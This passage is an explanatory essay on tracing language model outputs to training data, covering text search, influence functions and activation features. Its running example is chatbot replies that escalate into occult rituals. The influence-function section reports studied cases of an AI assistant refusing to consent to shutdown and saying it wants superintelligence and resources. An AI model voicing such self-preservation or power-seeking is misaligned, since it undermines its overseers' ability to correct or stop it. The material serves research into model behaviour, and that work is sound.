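Here $f(q, D)$ is the number of times the word $q$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length. The corpus has $N$ documents, of which $n(q)$ contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain. The fraction grows each time the document repeats the word, but more and more slowly, and it never exceeds $k_1 + 1$, where $k_1$ is usually between 1.2 and 2. The constant $b$, usually 0.75, keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they have more words.

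In an invented corpus of a million documents, some words of the ritual sentence might have these weights:

| Word | Documents containing it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Molech | 100 | 9.2 |
| ember | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| kneel | 2,000 | 6.2 |
| holy | 20,000 | 3.9 |
| chosen | 40,000 | 3.2 |
| the | 990,000 | 0.01 |

This example uses two documents of average length, with $k_1 = 1.5$. A Bible dictionary entry mentions Molech ten times and has none of the other words in the table except "the". Its fraction for "Molech" is 2.17, so it scores about 20. A page from a ritual manual for another god has "kneel", "holy" and "chosen" once each, and scores 13.3. The dictionary entry scores much higher, although its register is nothing like the reply's.

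When the question is about register, BM25 typically returns texts on the right topic but in the wrong style. For the ritual sentence, it would return Bible dictionaries, commentaries on Leviticus and perhaps a Warhammer wiki. These results are still useful for testing the Warhammer explanation, because they show several candidate clusters side by side. BM25 also matches exact spellings. Many English writers spell the god's name "Moloch", and unless the researcher adds that spelling to the query, it won't count toward their texts' scores.

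BM25 runs on ordinary processors, using an index that lists which documents contain each word. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier project that indexed 35 terabytes of text with Elasticsearch, a search engine that ranks by BM25 by default, and produced an index about twice as large as the text. OLMoTrace doesn't need such an index because it uses BM25 only to sort the documents that exact matching has already found, with the user's prompt and the reply together as the query. So BM25 can move the parking complaint down the list, but it can't add a document about Molech that exact matching missed.

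### Nearest neighbours among embeddings

Neither method would connect the ritual sentence to a passage like "Bow down, little one. Fire picked its servant long ago." The two share no words, although they mean almost the same thing and have a similar tone.

Embeddings can make this connection. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a passage. Developers usually train the encoder on pairs of related texts, such as questions and their answers, until related texts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

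$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine between two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researcher enters a passage and gets back the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine with it. Comparing the query with billions of embeddings one by one would be slow, so search libraries group similar embeddings in advance and search only the groups nearest the query. This sometimes misses a closely matching passage.

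Most of the work comes before the first query. Cutting OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens into passages of 500 tokens gives about 9 billion passages. At 768 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, the embeddings fill about 14 terabytes, less than half the size of a suffix array for the same text. But the encoder has to process the whole corpus once, and even a small encoder with 100 million parameters would take a single GPU roughly 100 days. Embedding only a random sample, or only the documents that BM25 returns, takes much less computation, though the second approach misses any relevant document that BM25 misses.

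The results of an embedding search tend to be vague. For the ritual sentence they might include a vampire novel, a sermon, a New Age blog and a love poem. The same cosine of 0.8 could come from a similar topic, a similar tone or just the use of "you" to address the reader. The ranking also depends on the encoder, and one trained to match questions with answers will probably give more weight to topic than style. Readers can't verify a cosine by reading the passage, as they can with an exact match.

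### Tracing by hand

Before OLMoTrace existed, Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, traced a model's spiritual language by reading it. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, had two conversations with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, one mostly about consciousness (43,000 words) and the other about the end of the world (14,000 words). He steered both towards spiritual themes and repeatedly urged Claude to go further, so they are not examples of grandiose escalation. Beth Singler, who has done fieldwork among New Age believers, applied the methods she uses on human interviews.

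They sorted Claude's religious terms into ten traditions, including Hinduism, Gnosticism, Theosophy and the New Age movement. Many terms belonged to several traditions. "Crucible", "incantation" and "the Triple Goddess" all appear in their lists for Paganism, the New Age and Western magic. The phrase "desert of the real", which Claude also used, comes from the English translation of a book by the philosopher Jean Baudrillard. A character quotes it in *The Matrix*, and Slavoj Žižek later used it in a book title. Claude could have learned the phrase from any of these, or from the many web pages that quote the film.

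Shanahan and Singler also checked who had used each idea first, which a search of the reply alone would not show. In the second conversation, Claude took on the identity of Maitreya, the future Buddha, but only after Shanahan had asked it to. He had also introduced "mindfire", a term usually credited to a 1998 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and every imaginary object in the scene, including a cup of tea. A search engine would have found many training documents about Maitreya, but the immediate source was the prompt.

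Claude misquoted some of its sources. In a Buddhist mantra, for example, it wrote "parasamhate" instead of "pārasamgate". Shanahan and Singler suggest that such errors reflect a model generating text token by token without fully understanding it. That is plausible, but Claude may instead have learned the error from a web page. For an open model, an exact search could help decide between these explanations. If the misspelling appears nowhere in the corpus, the model can't have copied it. If it appears on one page, that page is a much more likely source than any page containing a common phrase.

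Nobody outside Anthropic could run this search for Claude. Shanahan and Singler couldn't rule out that the company had fine-tuned Claude on expert answers about consciousness, and their enquiries went unanswered. Their reading shows that Claude's outputs resemble many traditions at once, but it is less informative about which of them influenced the model most. The prompts make this even harder to judge. For instance, they noticed that Claude used no specifically Islamic terms, but it's unclear whether this reflects the corpus, the post-training or the subjects Shanahan raised.

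### What a match leaves open

In the OLMoTrace paper, Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the reply or as evidence for its claims. The model might have produced the same words without a given document, by learning them from other copies or combining smaller pieces.

Original human writing also contains passages that match a large corpus. In the infini-gram paper, Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with 360 billion tokens of other text, after removing anything that overlapped too heavily with those documents. For at least half the tokens in the documents, the six tokens before them appeared in the same order in the corpus. OLMo 2's training data is nearly 13 times as large, so somewhat longer matches should be common there by chance. The researcher therefore needs a control, such as a plain reply to the same question or ritual prose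 that a person wrote after the corpus was complete. She can run the same search on the control and see whether the mystical reply matches more.

Common phrases have too many possible sources. The infini-gram documentation gives the example of "University of Washington", which occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama. Ten documents picked at random from those matches are not meaningful as sources, although the number of occurrences in each cluster might be informative.

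Paraphrase causes the opposite problem, because it can hide the true source completely. The clearest evidence comes from *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which renamed the variables and functions in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method in mean reciprocal rank, a measure that is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. Each new name had split the snippet into short pieces that many other documents share. A writer can reword prose much more freely than code, so the problem is probably worse for ritual language. In research on memorisation, *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026)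 also detected significantly more memorised text when it counted near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones.

Even a correct match may explain the wrong part of a reply. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. A small share is to be expected for the decision, since it is much shorter than the reasoning. But escalation raises a similar difficulty. A search can find where "kneel before" occurs, but it can't look up the shift from answering a question to inviting the user into a rite, because that shift is not a string of words.

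For closed models like ChatGPT, these searches use a proxy corpus instead of the actual training text. Xu and colleagues have indexed a much larger proxy, with 46 terabytes of text that includes three crawls of the public web from early 2025. The index takes up only 44% as much space as the text itself, but a query takes seconds instead of milliseconds. The crawls are unfiltered, so they still differ from what a developer trains on. A page that appeared after a model's training also can't be a source. For example, a search for "The Gate of the Devourer" on today's web returns news articles about ChatGPT's reply. Shanahan and Singler suggest that if a web search can't find a model's phrase, the model is probably doing more than repeating its training data. This is reasonable for long phrases, but ordinary search engines leave some pages out of their results, so a failed search is weaker evidence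 than a count of zero in a full index.

Search is still a sensible place to start, mainly because it takes little compute. OLMoTrace needs no GPU, and anyone who doubts a result can read the matching document. Jiacheng Liu, who led the project, told VentureBeat that while building OLMo 2, the Ai2 team learned through OLMoTrace that some of its post-training data "was not good". Matches were enough for this purpose because the team only needed to know which data to inspect.

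A researcher can use search in the same way to study escalation. Infini-gram accepts combined queries such as "Molech AND gate", which by default finds places where the two words are within 100 tokens of each other. Suppose she sorts the documents that mention Molech by website, and finds "gate" nearby in 400 of 1,000 pages of game lore but only 10 of 1,000 Bible commentaries. The word is then 40 times as likely in lore, and she can use the measured likelihoods in Bayes' rule instead of inventing them. If the lore explanation is right, adding "gate" to a question about Molech should make the model favour a reply in the style of game lore more than adding a neutral word does, which she can test in an afternoon. If it doesn't, that is evidence against the lore explanation.

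## Influence functions: estimating what each document contributed

Unlike a text search, influence functions use the model's parameters to estimate each document's marginal influence on a reply. BM25 would return the same documents for the ritual sentence about Molech even if someone replaced all of OLMo's parameters with random numbers. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

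### Deriving the score

The calculation starts from the gradients of two losses. A gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which a loss rises as that parameter increases. The first loss is the query loss, $L_q = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where the query is the prompt $x$ and reply $y$ that the researcher wants to explain. The second is $L_z$, the training loss on a document $z$.

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss $\bar L$ over all $N$ documents. If document $z$ now gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters move to $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so

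$$\nabla \bar L(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L_z(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L_z = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L_z$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Its entries measure how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves, or in other words how sharply the loss curves. The chain rule converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the log-probability of the reply, which is $-L_q$:

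$$s(z) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla L_q^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_z$$

With this sign convention, a positive score means that extra weight on the document makes the reply more probable. Adding a copy of the document corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/N$, and removing the document corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$. Other work uses the opposite sign. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang's original formula has a minus sign because it gives the change in the query's loss. Scoring a copy of the query itself is an easy way to check a program's convention, because training on that copy should make the reply more probable.

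### A model with two parameters

An example with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. The query's gradient is (1, 2), and the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.5. Because the Hessian is diagonal, multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides each component by the matching entry.

| Document | Gradient | Plain dot product | With curvature | With curvature and damping of 0.5 |
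|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 2 / 4.5 = 0.44 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 | 2 / 1 = 2 |

The plain dot product gives the two documents the same score. Accounting for curvature makes B's score eight times A's. Document A acts on the first parameter, where the loss curves steeply. Even a small change to that parameter would make the model worse at predicting the rest of the corpus, so giving A more weight barely changes it. The loss is almost flat along the second parameter, so giving B more weight can change that parameter much more.

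In a real model, the curvature in some directions is so close to zero that dividing by it would produce enormous, meaningless scores. Damping prevents this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. The last column of the table uses $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduces B's lead from a factor of 8 to 4.5. If $\lambda$ were very large, the curvature would no longer matter and the documents would tie again, so the ranking depends partly on a number the researcher chooses.

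### What the estimate means for a real model

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but developers stop training language models before that point, and many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well. The Hessian may then have negative curvature in some directions, which makes the formula hard to interpret.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and added damping:

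$$s(z) = \nabla L_q^\top\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L_z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is well defined for any model, but it answers a slightly different question. It describes what would happen if someone took the finished model and adjusted it to fit the document a little better, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its predictions on other documents.

The score therefore measures a document's influence only around the end of training. Suppose a few occult books helped the model form a general notion of an initiation early on, and thousands of later pages then reinforced it. The books might now score close to zero despite their early importance. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such events, including the formation of complex circuits inside a model. So a high score is better evidence that a document still supports the reply than that the model first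 learned the behaviour from it.

### Making it affordable

The full Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 quintillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses a much smaller approximation. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its full block would still need $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries.

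At each token, the gradient with respect to those weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two factors as independent, so it can build the block from two covariance matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. The eigenvectors of these matrices define a set of directions in the layer's parameter space. The eigenvalue correction then measures the curvature along each direction from data instead of relying on the independence assumption. To apply the damped inverse to a vector, the program divides the vector's component along each direction by the measured curvature plus $\lambda$. The eigenvectors and curvatures for this layer take up 352 million numbers, about five times as many as its weights.

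Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA, an older method that repeats a compute-intensive calculation up to thousands of times per query. The two methods agreed with a slow reference calculation about equally well, but EK-FAC was at least ten times faster than LiSSA.

Most of the compute now goes to the documents' gradients. Computing them for an entire corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. A GPU that could embed OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens in 100 days with a small encoder would need nearly 60 years to compute their gradients in a 7-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query gradients until hundreds of them fitted in memory, so a single pass over the documents could serve all the queries. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes much less compute, but it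 brings back BM25's bias and can miss documents that influence the reply without sharing its words.

Most researchers score a sample instead. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, which the GPU above could process in under two weeks. A random sample of this size is a poor way to study a small cluster because it would include only about one in 640 of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents. If 10,000 of those documents described the Molech of Warhammer, only about 16 would be in the sample. Sampling each cluster separately, then correcting for the different sampling rates, works better.

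Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided sampling with a method called TrackStar, which stores a compressed gradient for every document:

$$\bar g(z) = \frac{g(z)}{\lVert g(z) \rVert}, \qquad g(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L_z}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ scales each component of the gradient by its typical size, which the training software has already estimated. $P$ is a random projection that reduces billions of components to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. The matrix $R$ describes how the compressed gradients vary together and is used in place of the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimated it partly from the queries, so that anything common to all of them, such as the wording of a question template, has less effect on the score. The last step scales every gradient to length 1,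 so the score, which is the dot product of the document's and the query's vectors, is their cosine similarity, as in an embedding search.

"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens. The index took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, OLMo 2's corpus would need about 2.5 petabytes, compared with 14 terabytes for ordinary embeddings. But the TrackStar index has to be built only once and then works for any query.

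Two open-source libraries from 2026 have made these methods much easier to run. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) can either store gradients on disk for later queries or score documents as they stream past and keep only the scores. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, it ran EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters and plain gradient dot products on models of up to 72 billion.

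Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *dattri-LLM* that their library is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing one. They also ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 GPUs. Each run scored only 512 training sequences, so the runs show that the model fits in memory but not that scanning a whole corpus is now feasible. The library can also record gradients while a model trains, without changes to the training code, and it works with the code for OLMo. Someone training an OLMo model could therefore collect much of what attribution needs during the training run.

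Scores that take less compute may be inaccurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times on different data. EK-FAC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects, and TrackStar's had 0.18. A method called MAGIC reached 0.98, but it has to trace each document's effect back through every step of training, so for most open models it is practical only for fine-tuning. Checks of this kind take a lot of compute even for small models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, spent about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining to validate scores for grammatical patterns.

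### Surface wording and abstract content

None of the large early studies looked at mystical language. The closest evidence comes from Grosse and colleagues, who examined replies in which an AI assistant played a character. They used four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments, they scored at least 10 million pretraining sequences.

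In one exchange, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused on the grounds that it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the top sequences included a history of Anglican bishops in America and an article about an Israeli coalition government. They shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, but little else. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the computer Hal does not want the crew to leave. The next was a story about a man close to death in a desert, which shares the theme of survival but has no AI in it.

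Another reply is closer to the grandiose claims that the Gavalas family attributes to Gemini. When a user asked about its goals, the assistant answered that it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. The highest-scoring training sequence for the smallest model was about Minecraft servers, where players gather resources and defend themselves, while for the largest model it was an article on the danger of superintelligent machines. A researcher with only the small model might have traced the reply to text about a video game. The Warhammer explanation of the Molech replies could be the same kind of mistake, which researchers could check by comparing scores from models of several sizes.

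Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences in the training data, so they concluded that the role-play came from imitating examples and descriptions there at a fairly abstract level. They considered this only weak evidence against more sophisticated planning, since the influence behind planning could be spread over so many documents that none ranks highly. They also computed the influence scores using pretrained models, although the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model. Their results help explain how the assistant became able to produce such a reply, but not why it produced that reply rather than another.

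Influence was concentrated in a small share of sequences, but no single source dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a sequence makes the whole reply $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as probable. Among the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. "The Gate of the Devourer" therefore probably doesn't come from a single web page.

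Word order also had a large effect on influence. One test used the invented fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. A training sentence had high influence only if the description came before the name. When the name came first, the sentence had no more influence than the name alone. If this holds for lore, a page that mentions Molech and then describes its gate should score higher for a question about Molech than one that describes the gate first. Grosse and colleagues caution that the word-order effect may be a property of influence functions rather than of training as a whole.

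Documents in other languages can matter too. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same work, reports that the English sequences behind the shutdown reply also influenced its Korean and Turkish translations, and considerably more so in larger models. It also reports that the bottom and top layers were more sensitive to exact wording, and the middle layers to themes. EK-FAC scores are sums over layers, so a researcher interested in register could try computing them from the middle layers only.

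Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions for each. For the factual questions, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. The influential documents for the mathematical questions usually demonstrated a method, such as code that computes the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

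This suggests a test for escalation, although arithmetic is very different from ritual. Turning a question into an invitation may be something like a procedure that the model can apply to many subjects. If so, the same documents should score highly for "Molech", "initiation" and other cue words. If the scores for different cue words are uncorrelated, the model is more likely drawing on separate material for each.

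Chang and colleagues tested factual recall on more than 5,000 queries and found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that contained the fact. But training the model for one more step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as training it on BM25's. Many of TrackStar's passages supported a guess rather than stating the fact. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, its top passage was a biography of a different man called Alemayehu, which perhaps made an Ethiopian city a more likely answer. As models grew and trained for longer, the passages that most affected the answer were more often ones that stated the fact.

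The most influential documents for the ritual sentence may never mention Molech. They can still be correct results, but they are harder to judge by reading, because it is easy to invent a plausible reason why a document matters and sometimes the document is just noise. For example, the top passage for a question about where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a comedy podcast.

### Scoring the effect of a cue word

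A document can score highly on a mystical reply for reasons unrelated to mysticism, for example because it makes English prose about gods more probable. To remove such effects, the researcher can score each document on the mystical reply and subtract its score on the plain one. Sindlinger and colleagues call this difference the influence contrast. In their controlled tests on small models, the contrast was essential for some grammatical patterns, but a single score worked about as well for others.

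In an invented example, a long forum thread about ancient gods scores 0.050 on the mystical reply and 0.049 on the plain one, while a page of game lore scores 0.030 and 0.012. The thread ranks higher if only the mystical reply is counted, but its contrast, the difference between the two scores, is only 0.001, compared with 0.018 for the lore.

The same subtraction can remove whatever is not specific to the cue word. $D$, the measured effect of the cue word, compares the two replies after the cue prompt and again after a neutral one. Influence is linear in the quantity it explains, so a document's estimated effect on $D$ is

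$$s_D(z) = \big[s(z; y_{\text{myst}}, x_{\text{cue}}) - s(z; y_{\text{plain}}, x_{\text{cue}})\big] - \big[s(z; y_{\text{myst}}, x_{\text{neutral}}) - s(z; y_{\text{plain}}, x_{\text{neutral}})\big]$$

If the lore page scores 0.009 and 0.007 on the two replies after the neutral word, its effect on $D$ is 0.018 − 0.002 = 0.016, so nearly all of its contrast is specific to "Molech". A New Age blog might have an equally large contrast after both words. It would then make mystical prose more likely in general but would not explain the cue's effect.

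The researcher can combine the four query gradients and then score each document once. She can also average over several neutral words and pairs of replies without adding computation per document. With TrackStar, she should combine the gradients before scaling the result to length 1. If she scales each gradient separately, the four scores are no longer in the same units and subtracting them isn't meaningful.

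### Adding up the scores of a cluster

WIRED's explanation was about a whole body of fiction, so the scores of single documents are not enough to test it. Adding them up is justified in principle, because the effect of giving a whole cluster slightly more weight is the sum of the effects of its documents:

$$S_C = \sum_{z \in C} s_D(z) \approx \frac{N_C}{n_C} \sum_{z \in \text{sample}} s_D(z)$$

where $N_C$ is the number of documents in the cluster and $n_C$ is the number that the researcher has sampled. Ruis and colleagues did something similar when they counted which datasets their top documents came from. For mathematical questions, data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared up to ten times as often as its share of the corpus would predict.

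The trouble is that the winner depends on the unit of comparison, as these invented figures show:

| Cluster | Documents | Tokens per document | Mean score (millionths) | Sum | Sum per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game lore | 200,000 | 500 | 4 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Ritual manuals | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4 | 4 |
| General fiction | 50,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Encyclopedias | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

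General fiction has the largest sum because there is so much of it. Ritual manuals have the most influence per document, and game lore has the most per token. The sum is the right figure for estimating a cluster's overall contribution, but a developer who wants to reduce the behaviour while discarding as little text as possible would care more about influence per token. Each column ranks a different cluster first, so a report that gives only one column could make any of the three look like the source.

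Document length also distorts the scores. A document's gradient adds up contributions from all its tokens, so long documents tend to have large gradients. Without scaling, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. Scaling every gradient to length 1 fixes this but favours very short texts, in which a single mention makes up most of the gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues found fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the top results for factual questions. With scaling, a wiki of one-line stubs could outrank a collection of novels. The scaled scores also no longer add up to the effect of reweighting the cluster. They are useful for ranking documents, but I would not use them to estimate that effect.

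 The sum should therefore use unscaled scores.

Gradient size also depends on how well the model already predicts a document. A badly scanned grimoire full of misspelled names has a large gradient because the model predicts every line poorly. The model may have nearly memorized famous passages of the Bible, so their gradients would be small even if it learned much of what it knows about Molech from them. Chang and colleagues suggest that this kind of saturation may explain why the most common facts had fewer relevant passages among their top results. The researcher can partly control for length and gradient size by comparing each cluster with random documents that match it on both.

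Sampling error is a further problem, because a few documents have very large scores. For the shutdown query, the curve that Grosse and colleagues fitted to the highest scores has infinite variance. If the scores for a cue word behave in the same way, adding one more document to the sample could change a cluster's sum a lot. Drawing several samples would help show whether the order of the clusters is stable. Dropping the negative scores would make the noise worse, because random positive and negative scores mostly cancel in a full sum. The positive scores alone would keep accumulating, so the largest cluster would tend to have the highest total whatever the query.

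Even an accurate sum describes only a small change in weight. Quirke and colleagues note that these methods assume the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time. This assumption fails when clusters can substitute for each other, as game lore and occult manuals did in the invented ablation example. Each cluster could have a small sum there, and adding the two would not give the effect of removing both.

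### One reply and a whole conversation

All these scores explain a fixed reply to a fixed prompt, but grandiose escalation happens over many turns. Suppose ChatGPT's tenth reply is a full ritual script and several of its earlier replies were already ceremonial. The documents with the most influence on the tenth reply will probably be ones in which one ritual passage follows another. Those documents don't explain why the model first stopped writing in an encyclopedic style.

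Scoring each turn separately helps. The researcher can find the turn where the model first introduces an esoteric term and compute $s_D$ there, with a plain continuation as the alternative. This still explains only one step in one conversation, and another sample from the same model might have taken that step later or not at all.

A better target is the average amount of escalation over many conversations. If $R$ is a judge's escalation score for a conversation, $y_t$ is the model's reply at turn $t$ and $c_t$ is everything before it, then

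$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) \Big]$$

The standard policy gradient from reinforcement learning can replace the gradient of the reply's log-probability in the influence formula, so the researcher doesn't have to write a mystical reply. The Bergson library supports a version of it for single replies. The model answers a prompt several times, a judge scores the answers, and the program computes the gradient that would make the high-scoring ones more likely. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier study that used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly. Removing the documents this method identified reduced the misbehaviour at least about as much as filtering with a specialised classifier of harmful text. That is encouraging, but the documents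 came from a fine-tuning set, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

Two obstacles remain for long conversations. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues computed influence only through the layers that process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Attention carries information from earlier turns into the current one, so their setup may miss the documents that taught the model to build on what it has already written. The average is also noisy when escalation is rare. If 5% of conversations escalate, a sample of 300 contains about 15 that do, and nearly all the information about what drives the behaviour has to come from those 15.

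## Matching documents to features inside the model

Influence functions explain one reply, so their results depend on its wording. If ChatGPT had called its rite "The Threshold of Ash" instead of "The Gate of the Devourer", the top documents might have been different, even though the behaviour would have been the same. To study the behaviour itself, a researcher can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and then find documents that produce similar activations.

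### Turning a trait into a direction

At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point $h$ in activation space. Many recognisable concepts correspond at least roughly to directions in this space. A direction $v$ is a list of the same length, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept.

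One way to find a direction is to contrast answers that show a trait with answers that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues published a recipe for this in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the recipe to 240 traits, including "esoteric" and "ritualistic". For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair told the model under study to show the trait, and the other told it to avoid the trait. The model answered the same questions under both, and the direction is the difference between the average activations:

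$$v = \bar a_{\text{trait}} - \bar a_{\text{no trait}}$$

The subject of the questions cancels out because both sets of answers share it. Anything that tends to accompany the trait remains, so if the ritualistic answers also address the reader as "you" more often, the direction will partly measure that.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given a trait. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

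$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $z_f$ is how active the feature is on this token. The activities are never negative, and training forces nearly all of them to zero. One public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, and roughly 100 are active on a typical token. The features come without names, so a person or another model reads the text that activates each one most and writes a label for it.

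Neither method guarantees that the direction affects what the model writes. Researchers test this by steering, which *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes as adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$, while the model generates text. If a positive $\alpha$ turns a plain answer about Molech into a rite, and a negative $\alpha$ turns a rite into a plain answer, the direction influences the behaviour.

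### Mystical language and the assistant axis

Nobody seems to have published an SAE feature for initiations or chosen ones. The closest work on mystical language is by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as lawyer, debugger, oracle and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations over the answers that actually adopted the role to get a vector for each role.

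The main direction in which these vectors differed was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, prophets, ghosts and hermits at the other. The model's default character was close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of that default character minus the average of the roles.

Steering a model slightly away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on a role completely. Steering it much further often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical style, even when its role was mundane. Gemma, playing a statistician, called itself "a devotee of the statistical gospel". As the steering increased, Qwen tended to invent a human biography first and became mystical only at the extreme.

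This might suggest that a language model is mystical underneath the Assistant persona. The mysticism could also come from the list of roles, which Lu and colleagues developed with Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes wraiths, leviathans and oracles, so the average role may itself be rather mystical, and steering away from the Assistant means steering towards that average. Repeating the experiment with only ordinary occupations would help to separate the two explanations.

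The link between this axis and spirituality seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more continuations about being a therapist or consultant, and significantly fewer about a spiritual or religious purpose. They also ran the Gemma chat model's role-play answers through the base model, and the two models' vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99. Post-training therefore changed little about how Gemma represents a prophet when processing existing text, although this doesn't identify the documents it learned about prophets from.

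Models also move along the axis in some conversations that resemble grandiose escalation. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end, but they drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis quite well, explaining 53–77% of the variance, but it poorly predicted the change in position from the previous reply.

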